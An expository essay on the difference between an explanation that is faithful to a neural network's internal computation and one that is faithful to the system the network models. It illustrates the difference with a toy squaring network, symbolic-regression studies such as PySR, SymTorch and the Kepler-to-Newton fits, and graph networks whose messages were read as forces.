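# Faithfulness to a neural network's computation and faithfulness to the system it models

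## What can an explanation of a neural network be faithful to?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are the network's *activations*. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output, and an engineer can print every weight and activation and still not know what that method is.

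Scientists train such networks on planetary orbits, protein sequences, particle collisions and other data, and then want the result explained. This can mean explaining the steps by which the network turns an input into an output, or explaining the planets or proteins themselves, and the two are easy to confuse. An explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other, so it matters which one someone has checked.

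### The domain, the network and the explanation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use notation that distinguishes the domain, the network and the explanation. The *domain* is the system or subject that the network learns to predict, such as planetary motion or arithmetic, and f is the true function from its inputs to its outcomes. The trained network, h, approximates f, and the explanation, g, approximates h. They write this as f ← h ← g, with each arrow pointing at the thing approximated. On their account, g is a model of a model. They dislike calling both h and g simply "models" because this encourages people to read g as a description of the domain.

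*Faithfulness to the model* is the degree to which the steps of g match the steps of h. The match must also hold under *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal activation, made to see their effects. So g must capture the *causal structure of the model*, meaning the internal quantities that h computes and how changing one of them changes the others and the output. *Faithfulness to the domain* is the degree to which g correctly describes the system that produced the data. *Behavioural faithfulness* is weaker than either, requiring only that g and h give the same outputs, even if their steps differ. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find g. The accuracy of the network is separate from all of these because it compares h with f and doesn't involve an explanation.

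### A network that squares numbers by adding

Suppose a system follows the law y = x² for whole numbers. A network could model it without multiplying x by anything, because k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1, so the first x odd numbers add up to x². Layer k adds the k-th odd number to a running sum if k is no greater than x, and otherwise passes the sum along. For x = 3, the running sum goes 1, 4, 9. With ten layers, the network is correct for every x from 1 to 10.

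Suppose someone who sees only the inputs and outputs says that the network multiplies x by itself. This explanation is correct about the domain and matches all ten outputs, so its behavioural faithfulness on those inputs is perfect, but it is wrong about the network's computation. If we feed in 3 and change the running sum from 4 to 5 after the second layer, the third layer still adds 5 and the network outputs 10. Someone who knew that the network adds odd numbers could have predicted this. The multiplication explanation has no running sum to change, so it can only give 9 for x = 3.

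Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, formally define faithfulness to the model. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks into steps that people can follow.) An explanation E is *explanatorily faithful* to a model M, over a data distribution D, to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ that E gives for each layer i closely match the activations xᵢ of M on inputs from D. For x = 3, the adding account gives 1, 4, 9, which matches the activations. The multiplication account gives no values for the first two layers. Under this definition, faithfulness is a matter of degree and depends on the set of inputs, so an account may be faithful on whole numbers up to 10 and unfaithful beyond them.

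However, an explanation can match every activation and still be false. Consider a third account, on which layer k computes k times k without using the previous layer's output. This account also gives 1, 4, 9, and it matches every activation on every input from 1 to 10. The same intervention shows that it is false, because after the change from 4 to 5 it predicts 9, but the network returns 10. When Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the definition later in the paper, they also require the explanation's causal structure to be faithful to the model's at each stage.

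Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, close the gap by comparing functions. They ask whether the explanation is detailed enough to rebuild what each component of the network does, to within a chosen tolerance, and they note that running the comparison on data from interventions tests whether the explanation is causally faithful. In the example, "add 5 to the input" and "return 9" give the same output when the input is 4 but different outputs when it is 5. The researchers also doubt that layers are the right units, because one network can do in a single layer what another spreads over several, and some mechanisms run across layers. A squaring network that added two odd numbers per layer would produce 4 and then 9 without the intermediate 1, but "it adds odd numbers" would still describe it correctly.

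Here are four statements about the ten-layer network, sorted by what they are true of:

| | True of the domain | False of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the network** | "Going from x − 1 to x adds 2x − 1" (for x up to 10) | "No answer is ever above 100" |
| **False of the network** | "It multiplies x by itself" | "It doubles x and adds 3" |

The statement at the bottom right gives the correct answer, 9, for x = 3, so it would pass if that were the only value checked. The statement at the top right is false as arithmetic but correctly describes the network. The network's ten layers can add only the first ten odd numbers, which total 100, whereas squares have no upper limit. Similarly, a faithful explanation of any mistake a network makes has to describe something that is false in the domain.

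"It adds odd numbers" is also true of the domain as a relation between numbers. But if x is the side of a square field and y is its area, nothing in the field performs additions one after another. Oh and Jin use the phrase "structure of the phenomenon" only for its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, not for regularities that merely predict. So an explanation can get a domain's numbers right but misdescribe its structure, much as it can predict a network's outputs correctly without describing the steps that produce them.

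### Domain theory and model theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of knowledge that might help someone interpret a network. *Domain theory* is knowledge of the subject matter, such as the biology of proteins for a network trained on proteins. *Model theory* is knowledge of how neural networks generalise and how they represent what they have learned. They argue that all interpretability needs model theory, but that interpreting a protein network requires only minimal prior knowledge of proteins. They hope that biologists will instead learn something new about proteins from the network.

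The first half of this is sound for faithfulness to the model. A person can overwrite a running sum and watch the output without knowing anything about squares. Domain theory can even mislead at that stage, because a person who knows that y = x² will be inclined to see multiplication in the activations. The second half needs the extra premise that the steps in the network correspond to something in the protein, and comparing g with h cannot establish that.

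### Where the distinction comes from

Cognitive scientists met this problem when they wrote computer programs to simulate human thought, because a program might give the same answers as a person but reach them differently. Later writers take the distinction between weak and strong equivalence from Zenon Pylyshyn's work in the 1980s. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, explains that two systems are *weakly equivalent* when they compute the same input-output function. The equivalence is weak because establishing it ignores the internal workings of both systems. According to Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, *strong equivalence* also requires the steps to match. Every intermediate state of one procedure must correspond to exactly one intermediate state of the other, and whenever the first procedure moves from one state to the next, the second must move between the corresponding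 states.

Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One hypothesis is that it computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another is that it computes the same product and then adds 2n − n. The two formulas give the same output for every n. Flanagan would accept both as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour, and thinks it too strict to require that an explanation refer to real processes as well as predict. Buller replies that the formulas serve here as hypotheses about what happens inside the machine, and that at most one of them is true because each requires a different sequence of intermediate states.

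Flanagan's tolerance is reasonable for someone who only wants to know the next output, but not for someone who wants to change something inside the machine. Choosing the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either. Buller cites an experiment by Sternberg (1966), in which people memorised a short list of digits and then judged whether a given digit was on it. Reaction times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position, which suggests that people scanned the whole list every time, even though stopping at a match would be more efficient. Similarly, the fact that multiplication is the more elegant way to square a number is not evidence that a particular network multiplies.

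Psychologists have to infer intermediate states from clues such as reaction times. People who study networks, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, can read any activation exactly and intervene on it at will. They still lack a description at the right level. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to networks. The *computational* level concerns what a system computes and why (for example, it squares its input). The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and the procedure (it keeps a running sum of odd numbers). The *implementation* level concerns the physical realisation, which for a network means matrix multiplications on a chip. Explanatory faithfulness belongs to the algorithmic level. Some disputes arise because a sentence can be read at more than one level. In the example above, "it multiplies x by itself" is harmless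 as a loose way of naming the function but false as a description of the procedure.

The full trace of a network's arithmetic on a given input is always available as a faithful account at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that this trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. It is almost always useless as an explanation, because reading it doesn't help anyone understand the network. People who ask for a faithful account also want a short one, so the debate is about short accounts that might be wrong.

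In research on language-processing networks, the main worry was a different confusion, between explanations that are true of a network and explanations that people find plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked their field to distinguish the two. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the program's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because they could recognize errors from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg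 conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human-provided correct answers, since both reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do.

Plausibility differs from faithfulness to the domain. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing about a model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct. But experts tend to be convinced by what agrees with their knowledge of the subject, so explanations often have both properties, as "it multiplies x by itself" does. Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of faithfulness, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), makes the distinction that matters for science, between an accurate account of the model's decision process and a correct argument for solving the task, which is independent of how the model decides.

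Jacovi and Goldberg also found that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption but don't defend it, and the squaring example shows the problem with it. On inputs from 1 to 10, a network that adds and a network that multiplies make identical predictions. Under the assumption, a method that correctly gave the two networks different explanations would count as unfaithful.

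### "Interpretability" and "explainability" in physics

Jacovi and Goldberg, like many authors, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler distinguish them in their June 2026 review, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They define *interpretability* as being able to "understand, or approximate, the inner workings of a model" and to tell how it arrives at an answer. *Explainability* is the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant science. Interpretability depends on a model's form, so Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of its constant G. The standard formulas for the density of dark matter around galaxies are interpretable but not fully explainable, because physicists know how each parameter changes the curve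 but not why the curve has that shape. They argue that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, since one has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to physics.

That order of work is useful. The person who said "it multiplies x by itself" skipped the first step and went directly from the outputs to a textbook law. However, the two words do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of faithfulness. They describe how far a person can understand a model or connect it with known science, whereas faithfulness is a property of a particular explanation, which may be false. The phrase "understand, or approximate" is also broad. Gambhir and colleagues count symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs) as a tool of interpretation when it is used to mimic a network, and they treat the structure of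 the formula as the interpretation. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, a formula obtained that way has so far shown only behavioural faithfulness.

### Predicting failure

In practice, the distinction matters because only an account of the network's own computation predicts how the network will fail. For x = 12, the multiplication account predicts that the ten-layer network will output 144, but it actually outputs 100, as the adding account predicts when combined with the number of layers. Gambhir and colleagues make the same point with Newton's law. A physicist can tell from the law's form alone to avoid distances near zero, which is much harder to tell from a model nobody can read. A purely behavioural explanation could include the failure at 12 once somebody had observed it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the space of possible inputs is too large to cover case by case, so such an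 explanation must either leave regions out or smooth over them, and it is likely to fall short on *out-of-distribution* data, meaning data of a kind absent from training.

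## What does an equation fitted to a trained network describe?

Researchers usually use symbolic regression to get an equation from a trained network. The equation is often a known law, but whether this shows that the network has learned the law and uses it depends on which numbers they fitted the equation to.

### How the search works

Ordinary regression fixes the form of a formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants. Symbolic regression searches over the form as well. The user lists the input variables and the allowed operators, and the program combines them with constants into formulas, which it stores as trees. The tree for m/(r·r) has five nodes: the division, the multiplication, m and two copies of r. The number of nodes is the usual measure of complexity, though users can count some operators, such as sine, as more than one node.

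Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise how PySR, Cranmer's open-source program, searches for formulas. PySR starts with several populations of formulas. It draws a few formulas, usually two, from a population and scores them on a mix of accuracy and complexity. The one with the better score usually wins. The program copies the winner and changes the copy by altering, adding or deleting a node, or by swapping branches with the runner-up. After a set number of these tournaments, it simplifies formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tunes their constants, and it sometimes moves formulas between populations. Throughout, it keeps a list of the best formulas found at each complexity, called the *Pareto front*.

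Longer formulas generally fit better, so choosing by error alone would favour the longest. PySR instead scores each formula on the list against the next simpler one:

score = −log(error / previous error) / (complexity − previous complexity)

The score is the drop in log error per unit of added complexity. Here are three invented candidates for a force that depends on a mass m and a distance r, with a constant as the starting point and natural logarithms:

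| Formula | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | (starting point) |
| m/r | 3 | 0.2 | ln(2.5)/2 = 0.46 |
| m/(r·r) | 5 | 0.002 | ln(100)/2 = 2.30 |
| m/(r·r) + 0.01 | 7 | 0.0018 | ln(1.11)/2 = 0.05 |

The inverse-square formula ranks first by a wide margin. The last formula is more accurate, but it reduces the error by only 10% and adds two nodes. If these numbers came from a network whose outputs really were slightly too high, the last formula would describe the network better.

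The choice between formulas can also be close. In one front that Tan and colleagues published, the winning formula has complexity 18 and a score of 0.35, calculated from the errors. A formula with complexity 16 and different coefficients scores 0.34.

### Four procedures

Papers use similar language for four procedures that support different claims:

| Procedure | What the formula has to match | What success shows |
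|---|---|---|
| Fitting the data | Measurements of the domain | The formula describes the data; it says nothing about any network |
| Fitting the outputs | The network's outputs on chosen inputs | Behavioural faithfulness on inputs of that kind |
| Fitting a component | The outputs of one neuron, layer or block, given its inputs | The component's output varies roughly as the formula says |
| Replacing a component | The network's final outputs, with the formula running in place of the component | The rest of the network can work with the formula's values |

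None of these procedures reveals the steps inside the part that the formula covers. If we replace all ten layers of the squaring network with x·x, we have only fitted the outputs again. The answers for inputs from 1 to 10 stay the same, even though the original network computes them by adding odd numbers. We learn more about how the computation is divided across the network when the part we successfully replace is small.

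### Why accuracy is enough to recover the law

As before, let f be the true law and h the network. Suppose the network is accurate to within e, so that |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every input x in the sample. If symbolic regression is run on the network's outputs with f among the candidates, the error of f as a description of the network is |f(x) − h(x)|, which is the same number and so is also at most e. The true law therefore fits an accurate network's outputs well.

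If a network's outputs are within e of the true law, and the search returns a formula g within d of those outputs, then g is within d + e of the law. This makes fitting the outputs a reasonable way to study the domain, especially when the network has smoothed out noise or can supply more points than the experiment did. But the bound depends only on the outputs, not on how the network produces them. It would be the same if squares were computed by multiplying, by adding odd numbers or by looking up answers in a table. Recovering the law from the outputs therefore confirms that the network is accurate but doesn't show how it works.

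The bound doesn't guarantee that the search will find f or that the score will select it. It also covers only the quantity the network outputs, so a network can predict orbits accurately and still imply a wrong force law, as happened with a transformer that Tan and colleagues mention.

Tan and colleagues recovered a known solution from a physics-informed network because the network's outputs were accurate. Training such a network penalises outputs that violate a known equation. They trained one on ten data points and the heat equation, then used PySR to fit a formula to 5,000 of its outputs. PySR returned sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), which is close to the exact solution, sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t). The formula describes the temperature very well, but it is no evidence of how the network calculates its outputs, because training had already pushed them towards that solution.

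Li, Ji and Zhang (2022), in *From Kepler to Newton*, fitted a network's outputs using Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. They trained a small three-layer network on 25 observations to predict the planet's distance from the Sun, r, from its angular position, θ. They then gave the network 1,000 random angles and ran symbolic regression on its answers, using a program based on simulated annealing (a random search that grows less tolerant of bad changes as it goes on) instead of a genetic search. The formula with the sharpest gain in accuracy for its size was

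r = 1.510 / (1 + 0.0927 cos(θ + 0.545)).

This equation describes an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and its eccentricity is within 0.1% of the value Kepler calculated. On three held-out observations, the network's mean squared error was 7 × 10⁻⁸, a typical error of about 0.0003 for distances of around 1.5 (assuming the researchers did not rescale the distances). Any formula that fit the orbit well would therefore also fit the network's outputs well. Li and colleagues say that symbolic regression turns the black-box model into an interpretable one, but they used the network to generate 1,000 smooth points from 25 observations and never looked inside it.

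The search settings also helped. Li and colleagues allowed only cosine, addition, multiplication and division, and included cosine because the data looked periodic. An ellipse in these coordinates needs only one cosine and a few arithmetic operations, so its equation is short. Textbook laws tend to be short combinations of familiar operators, so a search that penalises length and offers those operators favours them, regardless of what the network computes.

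A second search in the same study shows that the tilt toward short formulas can produce one that is wrong in detail. To relate Mars's distance to its angular speed, ω, Li and colleagues supplied r, r² and r³ as variables and obtained ω² = 0.000298/r³. The constant is within 1% of Newton's GM (the gravitational constant times the Sun's mass), but r³ω² = GM is the law for a circular orbit, and Mars's orbit is an ellipse. On an ellipse, r²ω is constant by Kepler's second law, so ω² is proportional to 1/r⁴. For Mars, r³ω² varies by about 9% either side of GM. The circular law is shorter than the correct one when r³ is available as a single symbol. The distances in this search also came from the fitted ellipse, not from the network.

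Fitting a formula to a network's outputs can be more informative when the correct law does not get the best score, because the best-scoring formula may then describe the network's errors. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to do four kinds of arithmetic and fitted formulas to the final numbers in its replies. For three tasks, the correct formula was on the Pareto front but did not get the best score. For multiplication, the best-scoring formula was x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀), which gives about 351,219 for 484 × 726 instead of 351,384. They describe this as analysing "the true function computed by the LLM", and infer that the model is mostly right but makes systematic errors. Held-out problems could test whether the extra term captures a real pattern. Even if it does, it isn't evidence that the model calculates the sine of 484, because sine was one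 of only five operators the search could use to fit the errors.

### Formulas for layers and neurons

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, fitted formulas to all of a network's layers together. Their method, SRNet, finds one formula fᵢ for each layer and feeds each layer's result into the next. Every neuron gets its own scale and offset, so the predicted activations are hᵢ = wᵢ·fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ. The search minimises the mismatch with the network's activations at every hidden layer and at the output. This objective is much closer to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, because it penalises formulas that reach the right output through the wrong intermediate values.

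Under this requirement, the method mostly no longer recovered the textbook laws. For a network trained on the electric force between two charges, the combined formula contains a sine and the fourth power of a logarithm. For a network trained on 2 sin(x)cos(y), the formula is roughly 1.69 sin x, which replaces cos y with its average value. The networks may compute their outputs differently from the laws, but the method may also be too restrictive, since it lets neurons in the same layer differ only in scale and offset.

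Luo and colleagues conclude that the formulas can represent the hidden layers because every mean squared error is below 0.1. This threshold is loose, because the networks' hidden activations lie between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error of 0.1 means a typical error of about 0.3. In one example, three neurons had activations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the formula gave 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Other layers matched far better, with errors of about 0.01 and 0.0002 in the two hidden layers of the electric-force network.

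Luo and colleagues also tested their formulas outside the training range. LIME, a method that fits a separate simple model around each input, stayed closest to the network there, while SRNet's formulas tended towards the true function. They count this in SRNet's favour, which is reasonable if the formulas are meant to describe the domain, but it is an error if they are meant to describe the network.

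Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, deals with a different obstacle. A neuron may carry a simple quantity g in a distorted form φ(g), such as g³ or e^g, which makes its raw values hard to fit. Wetzel therefore fits only the direction of the neuron's gradient, which is the list of rates at which its value changes with each input. If f is the neuron's value, the chain rule gives

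∇f = φ′(g)∇g.

At any point φ′(g) is a single number, so it scales the gradient without turning it (or reverses it, if φ is decreasing). For example, if g = x₁² + 2x₂², then at the point (1, 1) the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of g³ is (54, 108). Dividing each by its length gives the same unit vector.

This is also why the method recovers g only up to an invertible transformation. Neurons that hold g, g³ and e^g have the same gradient directions, so the search cannot distinguish them. The transformation must be invertible because otherwise the neuron would lose some of the information in g. The method fails when there is only one input variable x, because every increasing function of x has the same gradient direction. For example, it could not determine whether the ten-layer network squares or cubes its input.

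Wetzel tested the method on networks that sort points into two classes. In one experiment, the class depended on whether x₁x₂ / [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²] was greater than 1. The method returned x₁x₂ − [(x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²], which Wetzel describes as a failure to learn the division. But the ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the difference is greater than 0, so the two formulas give every point the same class. The network could therefore learn the classes without representing the ratio, and the method may have described the network correctly even though it missed the formula that generated the data.

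Another experiment shows that a formula fitted to the data can differ from what the network uses. Points belonged to one class if x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and to the other if both were below 1. A formula fitted directly to the labels used x₁x₂ alone. The gradient method, applied to the network, returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. This sum correlated very strongly with the network's output before its final squashing function, but neither product alone did. The two formulas would classify a point with x₁x₂ = 0.5 and x₃x₄ = 3 differently, but the data contained no such mixed cases.

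Wetzel calls the method *functional* rather than mechanistic. It identifies the quantity that a neuron's value depends on, but not how earlier layers calculated it. It works poorly if the network spreads the quantity over several neurons.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2025) extended the method to internal neurons of networks that judge whether two measurements belong together, for example because they come from the same trajectory. The recovered formulas show the expected ambiguity. They include v² + x² where the energy is ½v² + ½x², and a matrix determinant with its sign reversed. Networks trained on matrices tended to learn the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). Patel and Wetzel obtained the determinant only after giving all the matrices in each training example the same trace, which made the trace useless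 for the task. So the quantity a network encodes depends on its training examples as well as on the domain.

### Putting the formula into the network

SymTorch, the software that Tan and colleagues released, replaces a component of a network with formulas. It records the component's inputs and outputs while the network runs on sample data, then uses PySR to fit a formula to each output. It then removes the component and runs the formulas in its place, so the user can measure how much the network's performance changes. The user can also retrain the remaining weights around the formulas. This may reduce the errors, but it produces a different network, whose accuracy is weaker evidence about the original.

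One test used the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour. The network compressed ten measurements to three numbers, and a small block of layers predicted how those numbers would change. Replacing the block with formulas nearly doubled the mean squared error on the training data, from 8.2 to 15.5, though both are small compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. On 200 new trajectories, the formulas had much lower error than the original block. Tan and colleagues suggest that the block had learned piecewise rules of thumb that fail to generalise. If so, the formulas model the Lorenz system better than the network does, but they misdescribe the network on new trajectories because they don't reproduce its errors.

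The researchers also replaced MLP layers in a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model has 28 of these layers, which process each word's activations separately. Each layer takes 1,536 inputs, far too many for symbolic regression, so the researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 before fitting. They measured the change in *perplexity* from the original model's 10.79. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts text better. As controls, they either removed the layers or kept the original layers and applied only the compression.

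| Layers replaced | Increase with formulas | Increase with compression only | Increase with layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |

The formulas capture some of the layers' behaviour. Replacing one layer with a formula does almost four-fifths as much harm as removing it, and replacing seven does about two-thirds as much harm as removing them. Tan and colleagues say this advantage over removal shows that the formulas capture the layers' behaviour, without limiting the claim to part of it. When one to three layers are replaced, compression alone does about as much damage as the formulas, so it probably causes most of the loss in those cases.

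These were also the easiest layers to replace, because the researchers started with those whose replacement did the least harm. Replacing only the model's second layer raised perplexity by 1,982, compared with 4.8 for compression alone. The experiment did better on efficiency, its main concern, since replacing seven layers made the model about 19% faster. But it offers little support for the idea that short formulas describe what these layers compute.

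Another option is to build the network out of formulas from the start. In *MorphingNet* (2026), every unit is a closed-form function, and training sets unneeded units to exactly zero. For data from y = 2 sin(x₁)x₂ + 1, one unit can compute something close to the sine, a product multiplies it by x₂, and the output stage doubles the result and adds 1. Because the network is built from formulas, the formula read from it is the network's own computation. However, the method then rewrites that formula into a shorter one with the same accuracy, which may not have the same steps.

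### Is a short equation an explanation?

Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, write that models are interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that this confuses interpretability with *sparsity*, meaning a compact formula made of familiar functions. They tabulate 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression, all of which treat sparsity as at least part of interpretability. Only two also include understanding the physical mechanism.

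Rowan and Doostan imagine fitting an equation to a beam's bending u under a force F and getting u = λ₁F − λ₂F². An engineer can interpret both terms, but only because they already know how beams behave. If F is instead the hours a student studies and u is the student's test performance, the equation is just as short, but nobody can say what mechanism the terms represent. Kepler's laws were also compact, but in Rowan and Doostan's view they became interpretable only when Newton derived them from mechanics and gravity about 70 years later. They propose that a learned model is interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles or is an empirical part of a model that does. By that definition, even a large neural network can be interpretable if it fills a known role, such as relating a material's deformation to its stored energy.

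The examples show that a short equation can leave the mechanism unknown. But under the proposed definition, a newly discovered fundamental law is not interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this awkward consequence. The dispute is partly about words, since in Gambhir and colleagues' terms, Kepler's laws were interpretable before Newton but not yet explainable. A readable formula is also useful without a mechanism. For example, a reader can see that the beam equation predicts that bending decreases as F rises above λ₁/(2λ₂), and can distrust it there. Rowan and Doostan themselves defend sparsity, arguing that someone may later derive a short equation from known principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but that there is little hope of deriving the formula for a whole neural network.

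An equation can satisfy their definition and still be false of the network it came from, because the definition concerns the domain. A short equation also isn't evidence that the network's computation is simple, since the search penalises length whatever it is fitting. But it does suggest a few specific intermediate quantities, such as r² or a product of two masses, that a researcher can look for in the activations and try changing.

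## Do the graph networks that yielded force laws compute with forces?

The best-known equations recovered from inside trained networks are force laws. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks on simulated particles, fitted formulas to one internal function and recovered the laws that generated the data. They describe the internal values of their more successful networks as "explicitly interpretable as forces". This is nearly right for some of the networks, but the evidence is missing for others, which predict the motion just as well.

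### Messages that add up like forces

A graph network represents a system as *nodes* joined by *edges*. In these experiments each node is a particle with a mass, charge, position and velocity, and edges join every pair. The design allows for three learned functions, each of them a small ordinary network:

- The *edge function* takes the features of a receiving particle and a sending particle and returns a list of numbers, called a *message*.
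- The *node function* takes the receiving particle's features and the sum of all its incoming messages, and returns a prediction for that particle, which here is its acceleration.
- The *global function* combines messages and nodes into a prediction about the whole system, such as its total energy. The force experiments don't need it.

The network resembles a physicist's calculation only in how its steps are arranged. A physicist works out the force from each of the other particles, adds the forces up and divides by the mass. Cranmer and colleagues point out that the network's learned functions can be anything and that a message can have many more components than a force. Training scores only the predicted accelerations, not forces.

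The simulations had four or eight particles in two or three dimensions, under laws that included gravity-like attraction, electric charge and springs. The researchers trained four versions of the network on them:

- *Standard*: messages have 100 components.
- *Bottleneck*: messages have two or three components, the same number as a force in that space.
- *L1*: messages have 100 components, but training penalises their absolute size, which pushes unneeded components towards zero.
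- *KL*: each component is a random draw from a bell curve whose mean and spread the edge function sets, and training penalises departures from a standard bell curve.

They then picked the two or three message components that varied most (for KL, those that departed most from the standard curve) and fitted each one as a linear combination of the components of the true force. R² is the share of a component's variation that the fit explains, so 1 is a perfect match. The table gives R², followed in brackets by the network's error in predicting accelerations on new simulations. The errors are comparable only within a row.

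| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 (49) | 0.947 (50) | 0.004 (52) | 0.185 (60) |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013 (1.2) | 0.980 (0.99) | 0.002 (0.94) | 0.425 (4.2) |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 (0.077) | 1.000 (0.069) | 1.000 (0.079) | 0.796 (3.5) |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 (0.051) | 1.000 (0.050) | 1.000 (0.055) | 0.332 (3.5) |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 (1.6) | 0.993 (1.6) | 0.990 (1.2) | 0.770 (9.3) |
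| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 (4.0) | 0.994 (3.6) | 0.977 (3.4) | 0.214 (9.8) |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 (0.047) | 1.000 (0.046) | 1.000 (0.045) | 0.883 (1.7) |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 (0.11) | 0.995 (0.11) | 1.000 (0.090) | 0.214 (3.8) |

The standard networks predict accelerations about as well as the bottleneck networks, even though their leading message components have almost no linear relation to the force. For charges in three dimensions, the L1 network has the lowest error of the four, but the R² between its messages and the force is only 0.002. For springs in two dimensions, the KL network has an R² of 0.883 but about 36 times the standard network's error. So we can't infer whether a network's messages are forces from how well it predicts, or the reverse.

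The formula search gave similar results. It recovered the force law from all eight bottleneck networks, six of the L1 networks (all except the two for charges), four of the KL networks and none of the standard ones.

### What a low R² leaves open

A low R² shows only that the components that vary most are not each a fixed linear combination of the force components, so the force may still be in the message. Suppose one component holds f + 10x and another holds 10x, where f is the force and x is an unrelated quantity that varies equally widely. Neither component has an R² with f above about 0.01, but the node function can recover f exactly by subtracting the second from the first. The test would also miss a force spread thinly over 100 components. Predicting the force from all 100 components at once would detect the force in both cases, but Cranmer and colleagues did the reverse, fitting one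 component at a time to the force.

The low scores on charges could have a simpler cause. The force on particle 1 is proportional to q₁q₂, and each charge in the simulations is +1 or −1. The edge function could leave out q₁ and send only the electric field of particle 2, and the node function could then multiply the summed field by q₁ without changing the predictions. Because q₁ reverses the force but not the field in half the cases, the correlation between the two would average out to zero, and R² would be close to the 0.004 and 0.002 in the table.

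This is only a guess. The formula search also failed on these two networks, and the paper doesn't print the formulas it returned, so we can't tell whether they looked like fields. A quick test would be to flip the sign of q₁ in the input and see whether the incoming messages change sign, as they would if they represented forces but not if they represented fields.

### Must narrow messages be forces?

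Cranmer and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that messages with the right number of components have to be linear transformations of the true forces. Write fₖ for the force that one neighbour exerts on particle i, eₖ for the message along that edge, vᵢ for the features of particle i and φ for the node function. Ignoring mass, the argument goes as follows:

1. If the network predicts perfectly, the node function turns the summed messages into the net force: φ(vᵢ, Σeₖ) = Σfₖ.
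2. If it predicts perfectly for any number of bodies, this also holds with a single neighbour: φ(vᵢ, eₖ) = fₖ.
3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives φ(vᵢ, Σeₖ) = Σφ(vᵢ, eₖ). Applying φ to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and then adding, so φ is linear in the message.
4. If messages have as many components as forces, φ can be inverted, and each message is a linear transformation of a force.

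Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave an earlier version of this argument in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* and called it non-rigorous. The algebra is correct if φ is continuous, as it is in these networks, but the assumptions may not hold.

The most fragile one is "any number of bodies", because each network trained on a fixed number. For example, four particles on a line could be joined by idealised springs that pull particle i towards particle j with force xⱼ − xᵢ. In a network trained on this system, the message could be just the sender's position, xⱼ. The node function would then add the three incoming positions and subtract 3xᵢ to get the exact net force. The predictions would be perfect and the message would have the right number of components, but no message would be a force. If the positions vary independently with equal variance, R² between message and force is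 0.5. The network would fail with a fifth particle, because it would still subtract 3xᵢ instead of 4xᵢ.
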